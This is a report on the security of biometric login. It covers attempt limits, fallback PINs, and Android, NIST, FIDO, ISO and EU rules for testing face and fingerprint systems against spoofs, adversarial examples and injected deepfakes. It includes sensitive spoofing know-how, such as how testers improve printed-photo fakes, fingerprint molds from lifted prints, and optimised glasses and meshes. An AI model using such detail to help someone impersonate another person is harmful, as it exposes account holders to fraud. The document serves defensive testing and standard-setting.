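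Temoshok and colleagues allow five consecutive failures before the user must wait at least 30 seconds between attempts, and they require the system to disable biometric login after 50. These limits double to ten and 100 if the system has a liveness check that meets their requirements. If the risk were 7% on every attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time, and the waiting would take only 45 minutes. The iPhone's limit of five is much stricter.

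But attempts are probably not independent. The 7% is an average over people and fakes, and the same average can arise in very different ways:

| How the 7% average arises | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody has a 7% risk per attempt | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| One person in ten has a 70% risk, the others none | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| The fake always works for 7 people in 100 and never for the others | 7% | 7% | 7% |

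The bottom row has the lowest risk after ten attempts, but the limit does not protect the seven people for whom the fake always works. An attacker who can find out who they are, perhaps by practising on a phone of the same model, needs only one attempt.

Experiments show that the risk does vary between people. In the IOActive phone tests, success depended on whose photo the testers used. When Wu and colleagues attacked a commercial access control device with projected dots, it accepted between 45.5% and 82% of camera frames, depending on which of ten victims they impersonated. For each victim, though, the longest unbroken run of accepted frames was roughly as long as one would expect if the frames were independent. Real systems may therefore lie somewhere between the rows of the table. (A frame is also not a full attempt.)

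Li and colleagues found that some deepfake programs never got past certain services, while others got past one service more than 90% of the time. An attacker can therefore gain more from extra attempts by changing his method after each failure than by showing the same photo again.

### Fallback to a PIN

Android treats the PIN, pattern or password as the primary way to unlock a phone and biometrics as secondary. Apple requires the passcode after a restart, after 48 hours without unlocking and when the owner locks the phone remotely. It also requires the current passcode to set a new one, so a thief who has only fooled Face ID cannot lock the owner out by changing it.

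The fallback stops an attacker who needs many tries to get a fake accepted, but not one whose fake works the first time. A thief who has watched the owner type the PIN doesn't need to fool the model. Temoshok and colleagues require services to offer a non-biometric alternative in every case, which helps people whom the matcher rejects but also lets an attacker pick the easier of two methods.

### Holding the device

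The federal guidelines require a physical authenticator alongside a biometric, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret key. This is partly because the false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation, faces and fingerprints are not secret, and few products allow a service to revoke a biometric record. Temoshok and colleagues add that a biometric comparison gives only a probable answer, whereas a password or cryptographic key is either right or wrong. A liveness check reduces the risk from copies, but the service has to trust the sensor and software that perform it. Biometric data also raise privacy concerns, especially when a service stores them centrally.

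At each login, the service sends a new random number to the user's phone. The phone compares the user's face with the stored record and, if they match, signs the number with its secret key. The service checks only the signature, so a criminal can't get in by sending it a deepfake of the user, even a perfect one. A recorded signature is useless too, because the next random number will be different.

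To get in, the criminal has to steal each victim's phone, and the owner may notice and lock it. An attack on a service that compares faces centrally needs no theft. If a fake works on 1% of accounts, someone who tries it once on each of 10,000 accounts gets into about 100, and a limit of five attempts per account never takes effect. Getting into 100 phones with the same fake would take about 10,000 thefts. This difference in scale is why Temoshok and colleagues prefer local comparison.

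Local comparison makes the service depend on whatever matcher and liveness check the phone maker chose. A central service can replace a weak detector for everyone at once and may identify the same fake being used on many accounts. Temoshok and colleagues allow the liveness decision to be made on the device or centrally.

A second factor also adds less protection when both factors are on the same phone, because a thief who holds the phone already has the key and only needs to pass the face check. Temoshok and colleagues require a separate biometric check for the login, even if the phone is already unlocked, but they allow the same face to be used for both, so a fake that unlocked the phone will probably pass the login check too.

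In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues used altered glasses to unlock a sleeping owner's iPhone and transfer the owner's money through a payment app. They had stuck black tape with a white spot on the lenses to imitate an open eye. They found that when Face ID detected glasses, it took no depth information from the area around the eyes. The face, sensor and phone were all genuine, so isolated hardware, attestation and the second factor had nothing to reject.

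### If the safeguards work, does the model need to be robust?

One can reasonably argue that the model's own robustness hardly matters. An attacker against a modern iPhone has to steal it, make an object that fools the model in both depth and infrared, and succeed within five attempts. The adversarially trained matchers described earlier rejected about half of rightful users or more, so installing one would constantly lock people out of their own phones to prevent a rare attack. On this view, developers should spend money on better sensors rather than on adversarial training.

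The disagreement can be put as a product:

chance of entry = chance of reaching the sensor × chance that the matcher accepts × chance that the liveness check then accepts

In the mesh experiment, device 1's matcher accepted 33 of 50 wearers and its liveness check passed 23 of those 33, so an attacker at the sensor had a 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.46 chance of getting in. A matcher ten times harder to fool would reduce this to about 0.046 if the liveness check performed as before. This improvement would prevent few break-ins on phones, since an attacker must first steal the phone and is unlikely to do so, but many more where anyone can reach the sensor.

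The argument against robustness is therefore convincing for a phone with a depth camera, and much weaker for systems that lack the other safeguards:

| | Must the attacker hold an enrolled device? | Does the service know the sensor? | What limits attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking an iPhone | Yes | Yes | Passcode after five failures |
| Logging in with a key stored on a phone | Yes | Yes, with attestation | The phone's own limit |
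| A door that opens to a face alone | No | Yes | Only what the operator sets |
| Opening a first account through a browser | No | Usually not | Little, if the applicant can start again |

At the door, the operator controls the camera and can install depth and infrared sensors. But the system cannot lock an account after a failed attempt, because the visitor has not claimed to be anyone. The operator could also require a card, which would restore the second factor and limit the comparison to one record.

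Opening a first account through a browser is harder to protect. Login rules are designed for existing customers and rely on checking that the same person has returned. A new applicant has no enrolled phone or key, because the service registers these only after she passes the check. Her webcam usually cannot sign its pictures, and it does not measure depth. The service can rely only on the identity document, a random challenge and its models.

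Account recovery can let an attacker avoid the second factor. If a bank lets customers who report a lost phone regain access with a selfie from a new device, an attacker can make the same claim and then needs only to fool the face recognition model. Chen and colleagues advise against allowing biometric login or password recovery on devices that the service has not authorised.

A robust face matcher solves only part of the problem, because it will still accept a good face swap. In the browser, robustness to deliberate attack matters most in the models that check whether the video and the document are genuine.

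## What do standards and laws require developers to test?

Android phone makers must test their biometrics with fakes, and NIST sets rules for logging in to US federal services. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, tests products whose makers apply for a certificate. All three sets of rules go beyond counting false matches between strangers. But most of the fakes they cover are copies of the owner's face or finger, and none explicitly requires testers to search for inputs optimised to fool the model.

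The Android, FIDO and NIST rules also don't cover doors, even though doors that unlock by face recognition alone are among the systems where a robust matcher would help most. Android's rules apply to phones and similar devices, and FIDO's rules for login devices assume a personal device that stores its owner's record.

### The requirements side by side

The table combines the Android Open Source Project's limits, the federal login guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues, and version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). FIDO runs two programmes, one for the biometric part of a login device and one for services that compare a selfie with an identity document.

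| | Android, Class 3 / 2 / 1 | NIST, federal logins | FIDO, login devices | FIDO, selfie and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 50,000 in every class | Shall be 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group | 1% or 1 in 10,000, depending on level | 1% at Level 1, 1 in 3,000 at Level 2 |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 10% in every class | Should be below 5% | 7% or 5%, depending on level | 7%, or 5% at Level 2 if the portrait comes from the document's chip |
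| Spoof acceptance rate, all fakes together | 7% / 20% / 30% | Should be below 7% | No limit | Below 4% |
| Spoof acceptance rate, any one kind of fake | 40% in every class | No separate limit | 15% or 7%, depending on level | 7% |
| People in the test with strangers | Not given | Not given | 25 or 245 | 25 or 100 |
| People in the test with fakes | At least 10 | Not given | 15 | 15 |
| Injection attacks | Classes 2 and 3 shall have an isolated path from sensor to decision | Should check the sensor; shall authenticate it if a server compares | Not tested | Vendor shall document its protections |

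All three Android classes have the same false match rate (FMR) limit. They differ in how often fakes succeed and whether malware could interfere with the data, which is consistent with Google's 2018 argument that ordinary error rates are a poor measure of vulnerability to attacks. A Class 3 phone can also go longer without requiring the PIN or password, up to 72 hours. The other classes must require it after 24 hours, and also after four idle hours or three failed attempts.

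Android's limits for Class 1 help explain the consumer test results, because a phone can unlock for a printed photo on one attempt in three and still comply, as long as other fakes succeed less often. Android did not require phone makers to measure the spoof acceptance rate for this class until version 13, and it warns that the class could be removed.

The FIDO and Android percentages are not fully comparable. FIDO counts transactions, each of which may include several attempts before the system accepts or rejects. It also counts a fake that the system fails to capture as a failed attack, because some systems respond to fakes that way, whereas Android excludes such attempts. Suppose a tester shows a photo 20 times, and the phone fails to capture it ten times, rejects it nine times and accepts it once. If each showing is one transaction, the spoof acceptance rate is 10% by Android's method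 and 5% by FIDO's.

### What "shall" leaves open

Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Temoshok and colleagues write that a face system shall have a liveness check, but only that testing should show a spoof acceptance rate below 7%. So a federal service could meet every requirement about fakes with a liveness check that hardly works. For fingerprints and irises, the check itself is only a recommendation.

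The guidelines are stricter about systems accepting a stranger as the user. A system must meet the required false match rate (FMR) in every demographic group, including groups defined by sex or skin tone where these affect performance, so a low rate in one group cannot offset a high rate in another. It must do this using the same fixed threshold for everyone.

Their section on injection attack detection includes the limits on attempts described earlier and the recommendation to check the sensor, but it sets no maximum success rate for injected data and describes no test for measuring that rate. Identity proofing is a partial exception. According to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*, Section 3.14 of NIST's guidelines requires injection attack detection, and iProov says it was the first vendor to get independent confirmation that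 it meets the biometric requirements.

### What a FIDO certificate covers

FIDO's false match limits depend on how many people the laboratory tests. Twenty-five people can form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. If none of n independent comparisons produces a false match, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1% for 300 pairs. Testing 245 people gives 29,890 pairs, which lowers the bound to about 1 in 10,000.

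Version 4.1's summary table assigns the limit of 1 in 10,000 to the two levels that test 245 people, but its text assigns it to one level that tests 245 people and one that tests only 25. The table is probably right. By the same arithmetic, the 300 pairs from 25 people are far too few to demonstrate that rate, whether at 95% confidence or at the 80% FIDO uses. Vendors at the levels that test 25 people must also submit their own data to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

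A FIDO certificate does not show that a product meets NIST's rule on demographic groups. FIDO's evaluation by age, gender and skin tone is optional. It measures only how often the system rejects rightful users, and that rate must be below 6% in each group. To support a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for one group, a laboratory would need about 245 people from that group.

Like NIST, the FIDO Alliance warns that the false match rate (FMR) doesn't measure resistance to dedicated attacks, so it also requires tests with fakes. The laboratory uses six kinds of fake that are relatively easy to make (Level A) and eight that take more effort (Level B). Since 2023 these levels have included deepfake videos.

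Version 4.1 covers injection attacks only in the programme for selfies and documents. The vendor describes in writing how it protects the product, and the laboratory checks that this description meets the requirement. The laboratory does not have to attempt an injection, although version 4.1 mentions that later versions may include such tests. But the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification*, a page promoting the certificate, lists injection attacks among the threats the certification tests for. A bank that relies on the certificate should ask which version the product passed and whether anyone tried to inject false data.

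FIDO has since moved to version 5.0. According to Biometric Update's report on the 2026 conference, the selfie programme now requires more people in Level 2 tests and sets lower limits for both false matches and false rejections, to bring it closer to NIST's guidelines. The report does not give the new figures. These changes make the test with ordinary users and strangers more demanding, but the report mentions no changes to the tests with fakes or injected data.

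### How Android's testers make and count fakes

In the first phase of Android's test, called calibration, testers search for the conditions under which a fake works best. In the second, they count its successes.

For a face, the tester enrols a person in bright light and then takes a high-quality photo or video of them under the same lighting and from the same angle and distance. The Android Open Source Project's instructions explain how to turn a print into a better fake:

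- Cut along the outline of the face and bend the paper at the cheeks, which slightly imitates depth.
- Cut holes for the eyes, so that the tester's own eyes can blink through them.
- Try different lighting, a smudged lens, and the phone held upright or sideways.

The tester then moves the fake through the range of angles described earlier. The other fakes are 3D-printed masks and photos or videos shown on a screen, and the tester calibrates each kind separately. The instructions also call for testing on the finished hardware where possible, because a model can behave differently with another sensor.

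For fingerprints, the tester must at least make fakes from prints lifted off a surface, as a thief would, instead of asking the owner to press a finger into a mould. The recommended materials include gelatin, latex paint and wood glue.

The counting phase needs at least ten enrolled people and at least ten attempts on each:

spoof acceptance rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (U × E)

Here E is the number of people, U is the number of attempts per person, and Sᵢ is the number of times the fake of person i unlocked the phone. With ten people and ten attempts each, seven successes in total give a rate of 7%.

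A fake is valid for testing only if the phone would accept it with the liveness check switched off. Otherwise a manufacturer could get an excellent result by using photos so poor that the matcher rejects them.

Ten attempts per person are too few for a precise result. Android recommends aiming for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. According to Android, this takes 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours of work for ten people, and a measured rate of 7% could still mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. A phone that just qualifies for Class 3 may therefore belong in Class 2.

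More attempts on the same ten people do not help if the fake works on some faces and not others. Suppose, as in the last row of the earlier table on repeated attempts, that it always works for 7 people in 100 and never for the rest. The chance that ten randomly chosen people include none of the seven per cent is

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%

In about half of all such tests, the phone would score 0% no matter how many times the tester tried. This would still happen about a third of the time with FIDO's 15 people. Android warns that performance can differ by gender, age and ethnicity, and asks testers to calibrate on a variety of faces. That should help if the vulnerable people share a visible trait.

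### Is 7% too lenient?

Android's rules, NIST's rules and several of FIDO's levels set the limit at 7%. When Google introduced it in 2018, Mohan explained that most fingerprint readers already achieved about that rate. This suggests that manufacturers can meet the limit, but it does not establish how much risk an owner or a bank can accept, which is the concern of the critics mentioned earlier who want a figure closer to 1%.

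The industry's limits used to be looser. According to the revision history of the FIDO Alliance's document, a January 2018 draft allowed any single kind of fake to succeed up to half the time, as long as most kinds stayed below 20%. FIDO lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, then added a level with a 15% limit in 2021.

FIDO partly answers the critics by expecting vendors to aim well below the official limit, because otherwise they could fail the test by chance. The margin they need depends on whether the limit applies to each kind of fake or only to the average.

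Suppose a laboratory makes 150 independent attempts with each of 14 kinds of fake, and the product fails if any kind succeeds in more than 7% of its attempts. If the true success rate is 7% for every kind, the product has about a 50% chance of passing the test for each kind, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all 14. If the true rate is 3%, its chance of passing all 14 is about 92%. A vendor who wants to be reasonably sure of getting the certificate therefore needs a true rate of 3% or lower.

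Android's limit for Class 3 gives much less protection against a single good fake, because the 7% is an overall rate. The Level B fakes may reach 20% together, and any one kind may reach 40%, although Android strongly recommends 7%. For example, if nine kinds each succeed 3% of the time and one elaborate mask succeeds 40% of the time, the average is

(9 × 3% + 40%) / 10 = 6.7%

The phone qualifies for the strictest class if the other Level B fakes keep that group's average below 20%, but it would fail every level of FIDO's certification. An attacker has no reason to use ten kinds of fake equally often and would choose the mask.

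The critics therefore have a better case against Android's rule than against FIDO's. Lowering Android's limit on the average from 7% to 1% would help, as would applying the 7% limit to each kind of fake separately.

### Do the tests include optimised inputs?

Google acknowledges that Android's face test mainly covers copies of the owner's face. It promised to revise the test if research showed that other patterns also fool depth-sensing systems.

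The printed meshes of 2023 arguably meet this condition, since all four devices they fooled had depth cameras. The meshes partly copied the victim's face, and Android already tests 3D-printed masks, but a tester who follows the instructions makes a mask that resembles the owner as closely as possible. The instructions don't tell her to optimise the mask's shape and colour against a matcher, as Yang and colleagues did with their meshes.

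The fingerprint test also mainly covers copies of the owner's finger, so the standard procedure does not include MasterPrints, which match many people but are not copies of any one person's fingerprint.

Android's rules allow manufacturers to test more than the listed fakes, and Android asks them to devise a reasonable test when researchers discover a new attack that the instructions do not cover. An optimised mask could also satisfy the rule on valid fakes, since it is designed to be accepted by the matcher. Expanding the list of fakes could close the gap without changing how the test counts successes.

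The ISO/IEC 30107 standards, on which the FIDO and NIST tests draw, have a similar gap. They define a presentation attack as presenting any object or biometric characteristic with the aim of interfering with the system. Patterned glasses clearly qualify, but the definition does not require laboratories to include them, so a product can pass a test under these standards without being tested against an optimised pattern.

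ISO/IEC 19989, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, comes closer. Its second part covers recognition performance and its third covers liveness checks. According to the FIDO Alliance, the second part includes attacks on captured data that exploit specific behaviour of the recognition, such as weaknesses in the algorithm. This description fits adversarial examples well, although it does not mention them by name.

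Temoshok and colleagues recommend testing liveness checks with the first and third parts of this standard, or with a more general one, ISO/IEC 19792. They do not mention the second part in that recommendation. ISO/IEC (2025) describes the current edition of 19792 as covering recognition performance, presentation attack detection and privacy, but not communication channels. A federal service could therefore follow the recommendation without anyone examining the matcher for weaknesses of this kind.

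ISO/IEC began work on a new edition of the third part in March 2026, and a replacement for the first part is also in draft, so ISO/IEC could add optimised inputs.

### Rating an attack by its difficulty

Injection attacks have separate standards. The European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099 in 2024, and ISO/IEC is developing an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the testing laboratory iBeta now offers tests against CEN/TS 18099 and that ISO/IEC plans to publish 25456 in 2027.

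The first working draft of the international ISO/IEC standard, from April 2025, divides injected data into unmodified, modified and artificial samples. To illustrate these, it lists replayed recordings, morphed pictures, deepfakes and synthetic faces, but not adversarial examples. Adversarial examples still fit the definition of a modified sample, which includes any sample that an attacker alters to impersonate somebody. The draft also notes that an attacker may tailor the data to one system.

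Under the draft, a product has a vulnerability if an attack works once and the evaluator can reproduce it, whereas Android's and FIDO's rules use a success rate over many attempts. The evaluator then scores the attack's difficulty, adding points for the work of discovering it and of using it again. A product fails at the Substantial level if an attack scores 39 points or fewer. A harder attack counts as residual risk, and the product can still pass.

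Two invented examples show how this would apply to optimised inputs. In the first, an expert spends three weeks developing a program that uses a surrogate model, and anyone can then run it in less than an hour. In the second, specialists in two unrelated fields need closely guarded information about the matcher and more than 25 days of work, both to develop the attack and to repeat it. Each cell gives the points for discovery and then for reuse.

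| Factor | Finished program | White-box attack by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 + 0 | 10 + 10 |
| Expertise | 5 + 0 | 7 + 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 6 + 5 |
| Equipment, access, photo of the victim, supervision | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | 11 | 44 |

The finished program falls in the lowest band above "no rating", so a product that it defeats would fail at the Substantial level. A product defeated only by the specialists' attack could still pass. This scoring seems a sensible response to the objection that criminals do not compute gradients, because it reflects how easy the attack becomes once someone else has computed them.

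Evaluators using this method test only the attacks they think of. At the Substantial level, the draft requires at least ten kinds of injected data and two ways of injecting them, and allows 25 working days for the whole evaluation. Some kinds must be missing from the product's security documents, but none has to be optimised against the matcher, so a laboratory could meet the requirement using only different deepfake programs.

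The evaluator must also check that the product does not achieve its security by rejecting too many legitimate users. The draft calls for at least 300 attempts by legitimate users and recommends that no more than 15% fail. That limit would exclude the adversarially trained matchers discussed earlier.

The draft may still change, as ISO/IEC continued to list it as a working draft in 2026. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the European Association for Biometrics expects the final standard to keep a scoring system based on difficulty. Another ISO/IEC project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, will cover how to test and report deepfake detection. That should make vendors' claims easier to compare, but a deepfake test does not measure resistance to optimised inputs.

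Even a good injection test would leave out patterned glasses and printed meshes, because the draft excludes attacks on the sensor. A developer has to combine the injection test with a liveness test, and neither specifically requires an attack on the matcher.

### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act leaves the choice of tests and acceptable error rates to technical standards and to the developer.

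However, the Act's rules on biometrics do not class most access control as high-risk. Annex III includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who she claims to be. Recital 17 explains that this exclusion applies to unlocking a device, using a service and entering premises, so it normally covers a phone's face check and a bank's selfie check.

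A door that searches all employees' records is less clear, because nobody claims a particular identity there. But the Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. An employee who walks up to a camera to open a door is actively involved, so the door is probably outside the class as well. Article 15 would apply more clearly to a system that picks faces out of a crowd. (The duties for systems in Annex III do not apply yet.)

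This distinction exists because identifying strangers in public threatens privacy and other rights on a scale that unlocking a phone does not. But a classification based on that harm is a poor guide to where attackers have most to gain, and it exempts the systems that criminals try to enter.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements and classes biometric readers as "important" products, which face stricter checks. As adopted, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess the risks of their products and protect them against unauthorised access. Those who do not follow recognised European standards will need an outside body to assess their biometric readers. A duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting began on 11 September 2026.

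This law would apply to the maker of a door reader, unlike the Android, NIST and FIDO rules. It does not mention adversarial examples, so the amount of testing it leads to will depend on the standards manufacturers follow. If those standards adopt today's copy-based tests, a reader could comply without being tested against an optimised pattern.

Europe has further rules for remote identity proofing. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft lists documents from France's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies, a Spanish security guide for video identification, and a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, all of which recognise that injection attacks are feasible. Their legal force varies, and a technical specification binds a provider only when a law, certification scheme or contract refers to it.

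### The position in the United States

US federal law does not appear to impose a comparable general duty to test private face or fingerprint logins against optimised inputs. NIST wrote its guidelines under a law on the security of federal information systems. They do not cover national security systems, and private organisations may use them voluntarily.

A private bank can adopt the guidelines or require a FIDO certificate from its supplier. Either choice would give it evidence of how well the system rejects strangers and common fakes. To also learn whether someone can optimise an input to fool its matcher, the bank has to require that test in the contract.

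## What should a robustness requirement for such a model contain?

If the bank's contract requires that "the model shall be robust against adversarial examples", the bank and the supplier could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the product passed. The bank could take the clause to mean that no adversarial example exists, which no supplier can achieve, because any matcher that recognises a customer will also accept some input that is not her. The supplier could take it to mean only that some attack failed, and any supplier can meet that standard by picking a weak attack.

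A mathematical proof will not settle the dispute either. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. Nobody has comparable proofs for the widely used learning algorithms. A testable requirement therefore has to be narrower. It has to specify the attacker's means and goal, and the largest share of attempts that may succeed. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because it depends on the application, so the bank has to set that limit itself.

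### Describing the attacker

*FACESEC*, the 2021 testing framework, describes an attacker by the kind of change he makes to a picture, what he knows about the matcher, whether he wants to avoid recognition or pass as somebody else, and whether he can make a new pattern for each picture or must reuse one for many.

The results depend heavily on these choices. Against FaceNet, patterned stickers on the cheeks and forehead succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data, and 92% of the time when he knew only the network's architecture. With full knowledge, patterned glasses made for a single photo always beat another matcher, ArcFace18. When one pattern had to work on 20 photos, the success rate fell to 8%. A supplier could truthfully report either 8% or 100% for glasses against that matcher. (All these attackers were trying to avoid recognition among 100 known people,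 so none of the figures is the rate at which somebody would get into an account.)

An attacker at a login has to pass as one particular customer, but at a door that opens to a face alone he can pass as anyone enrolled, which is easier.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists six capabilities an attacker may have, including control over the training data, the model or the source code. Someone attacking a login can usually only choose the input and submit queries. If the bank also worries about tampering during development, it needs separate rules for the supplier, because tests with faces would rarely reveal a hidden trigger in the model. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises the NIST taxonomy as complex and overlapping, and sorts attacks by technical method instead. The bank can use either list as a checklist, but it still has to decide which attacks apply to its own login.

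The attacker's budget is the part of a robustness requirement that academic tests most often leave out. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that researchers often treat an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. Certifiers of smartcards and similar products use a finer scale called attack potential. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists its five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The developer states how strong an attacker the product should resist, and the evaluator tests it against an attacker of that strength.

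The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) assigns separate points for finding an attack and for carrying it out, then adds them together. The ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks does the same. A robustness requirement should likewise give the attacker one budget for finding an attack and another for carrying it out.

Existing biometric tests mostly use the low end of this scale. According to slides by Schuckers, FIDO's easiest level assumes a layman with standard equipment and less than a day, who might, for example, print a photo from social media. Biometric ITC (2023), a technical community that maintains security requirements for biometric products, limits its required attacks to those rated "Basic". Optimising a mask against a surrogate matcher takes more skill than these attacks, so a bank that wants it tested has to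 set a larger attacker budget.

### Inputs, product and threshold

A developer who knows exactly which inputs the tester will use can protect the model against those and little else. *FACESEC* describes tests of an existing form of adversarial training that pastes optimised rectangles onto faces. After this training, one matcher, VGGFace, still recognised more than 70% of people wearing patterned glasses or stickers, but it remained very vulnerable to patterned face masks. The masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five matchers retrained in this way. The bank should therefore define the permitted inputs by what an attacker can do, such as print, wear or project something, and give glasses and masks only as examples.

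*FACESEC* adds its glasses and masks to image files. It describes this as a cautious substitute for physical tests, because someone editing a file has more freedom than someone who must print and wear the pattern. That is reasonable for a colour camera, but a flat image leaves out depth and infrared light, which a real attacker might also manipulate. The tests also include no liveness check.

The tester should attack the finished product, including the camera, the protection against injected data, the liveness check, the matcher and the limit on attempts. The Android Open Source Project notes that voice-unlocking models calibrated in an echo-free room with several microphones behave very differently on a phone with one microphone in a noisy place. Separate results for each component still help identify which one failed.

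All the figures must come from the same version of the model at the same threshold. Otherwise the supplier could test attacks at a strict threshold and ordinary customers at a lenient one, then report two good results that no single configuration achieves. The requirement should count a complete login, with as many tries as the app allows, as one attempt, because an attacker can use all of those tries.

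### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. As with FIDO's 300 pairs of strangers, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no success would be only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

To support a limit of 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

A rule that allows no successes is hard on good products. With a true success rate of 0.1%, a product has about a one in four chance of failing such a test by bad luck. The bank can reduce this risk, without weakening the limit, by paying for more attempts:

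| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a product with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. If the tester makes 30 attempts on each of ten people, she may in effect have only ten observations, for the same reason that extra attempts may not help Android's testers. Ten observations without a success are compatible with a fake that works against up to 26% of people. She should recruit many victims and attack each once.

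An average can also hide a group for whom the attack works well. If a fake succeeds against 10% of a group that makes up 5% of customers, and against nobody else, the average is only 0.5%. The bank therefore needs a separate limit for each group, and enough people from each group to test it. Showing that the success rate in a group is below 5% takes 59 people if no attack succeeds, or 93 if at most one does. Age, sex and skin tone are obvious ways to define groups, but the vulnerable people may have something else in common. When an attack succeeds, the tester should repeat it on the same person to see whether it was luck, and then look for similar people.

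Even with a perfect sample of people, a test covers only the attacks that the tester tried. Three hundred failed attacks with photos don't set an upper limit on the success rate of a mask, or of a better photo made next year.

### Fixed test suites and attackers who adapt

One way to cover more attacks is to collect a large set of altered pictures and test every matcher on it. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes such a collection, called RobFace, which covers eight kinds of change: two kinds of small pixel change, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose.

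The pictures with glasses come from 6,000 pairs of photos. One photo in each pair was altered step by step, using the gradients of one matcher, and about 600,000 versions were kept, ranging from harmless to very misleading. A search program then selected 2,334 of these, looking for a set on which the scores of five matchers agreed as closely as possible with the results of a full gradient attack on each matcher. A new matcher only has to compare the selected pairs, and its score is the share it gets right.

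Across nine matchers, including some that played no part in the selection, RobFace's correlation with the full attacks ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for several other changes. RobFace was about 200 times faster, averaging 14 to 167 seconds for each kind of change, depending on the matcher, compared with 19 minutes to almost four hours for the full attack.

A high correlation means that RobFace ranks matchers in roughly the right order, but it doesn't make the score an accurate estimate of how often an attack succeeds. For changes in lighting, Zhang and Sun report a visible gap between the two measures even though the correlation was 0.99. The score also combines wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, because some pairs show the same person and others show different people. A matcher that wrongly rejects customers can therefore get the same score as one that lets impostors in.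 Like *FACESEC*, RobFace tests matchers on files, without a sensor or liveness check.

The larger problem is that a supplier can train on a public test suite. Zhang and Sun tried this with a matcher that had scored 0 on the glasses pictures, and its score rose to 0.98. On a new set of pictures selected with a different random seed, the retrained matcher scored 0.52. They interpret the remaining gain as a real improvement, because training on the suite is a form of adversarial training. That is plausible, but the new set came from the same pool of altered photos. A new gradient attack on the retrained matcher would have been better evidence, but they do not report one.

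An attacker can also exploit a fixed test suite by looking for something it leaves out. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well on weak tests but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In one project, researchers defeated 13 published defences this way. The guidelines that came out of such work call for testing with adaptive attacks.

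An adaptive test is harder to repeat, and its result depends on the tester's skill. If two specialists find nothing in 20 days, two better ones might still find something. The bank can get some of the advantages of both methods by dividing the test into two phases. The specialists first search freely for the best attack they can make, then stop changing it and count how often it works on people they have not used before. Reusing the same people would make the count too high, because the specialists would have tuned the attack to those faces.

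Fixed test suites remain useful for quickly checking whether an update has made a matcher worse. The supplier should not see the suite the bank uses.

### After release

A test result applies to the version the laboratory tested. Zhang and Sun argue that developers must evaluate robustness again for each new version of a matcher. They must also do so for a new liveness check or camera, since either can change which inputs get through.

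A change of threshold needs less work if the laboratory recorded the scores. Raising the matcher's threshold cannot make it accept an input that it previously rejected, so the bank only has to check how many more customers the matcher rejects. Lowering the threshold also requires a new search for attacks, because some that scored just below the old threshold may now succeed.

Monitoring can show whether the bank's assumptions about attackers were right. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US identity verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. A bank that wrote its requirement with an occasional thief in mind would expect far fewer attempts. But such counts include only the attempts the service noticed. To find the others, the bank has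 to trace reported frauds back to the login and keep enough data to see which version of the model accepted the attacker.

Outside researchers may find a weakness before criminals do, so they need a contact address and permission to test their own accounts. The bank must also be able to act on their reports. Retraining a matcher can take weeks, but the bank can switch off face login in minutes if it has prepared for this and customers have another way to log in. Going back to the previous model helps only if it resists the same attack.

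### An example for an imagined bank

The example below uses an invented bank, and its limits are also invented to illustrate a requirement, not to recommend values. Customers log in by face from a phone that holds a registered key. The bank compares the faces on its own server, using a matcher that other companies can also rent. After three failed tries, the app asks for a PIN.

1. The laboratory shall test the production version as a whole, with its normal threshold and limit on tries. It shall use the five phone models most common among customers and the supported model with the weakest camera.
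2. An attack succeeds if it opens a chosen customer's account within three tries.
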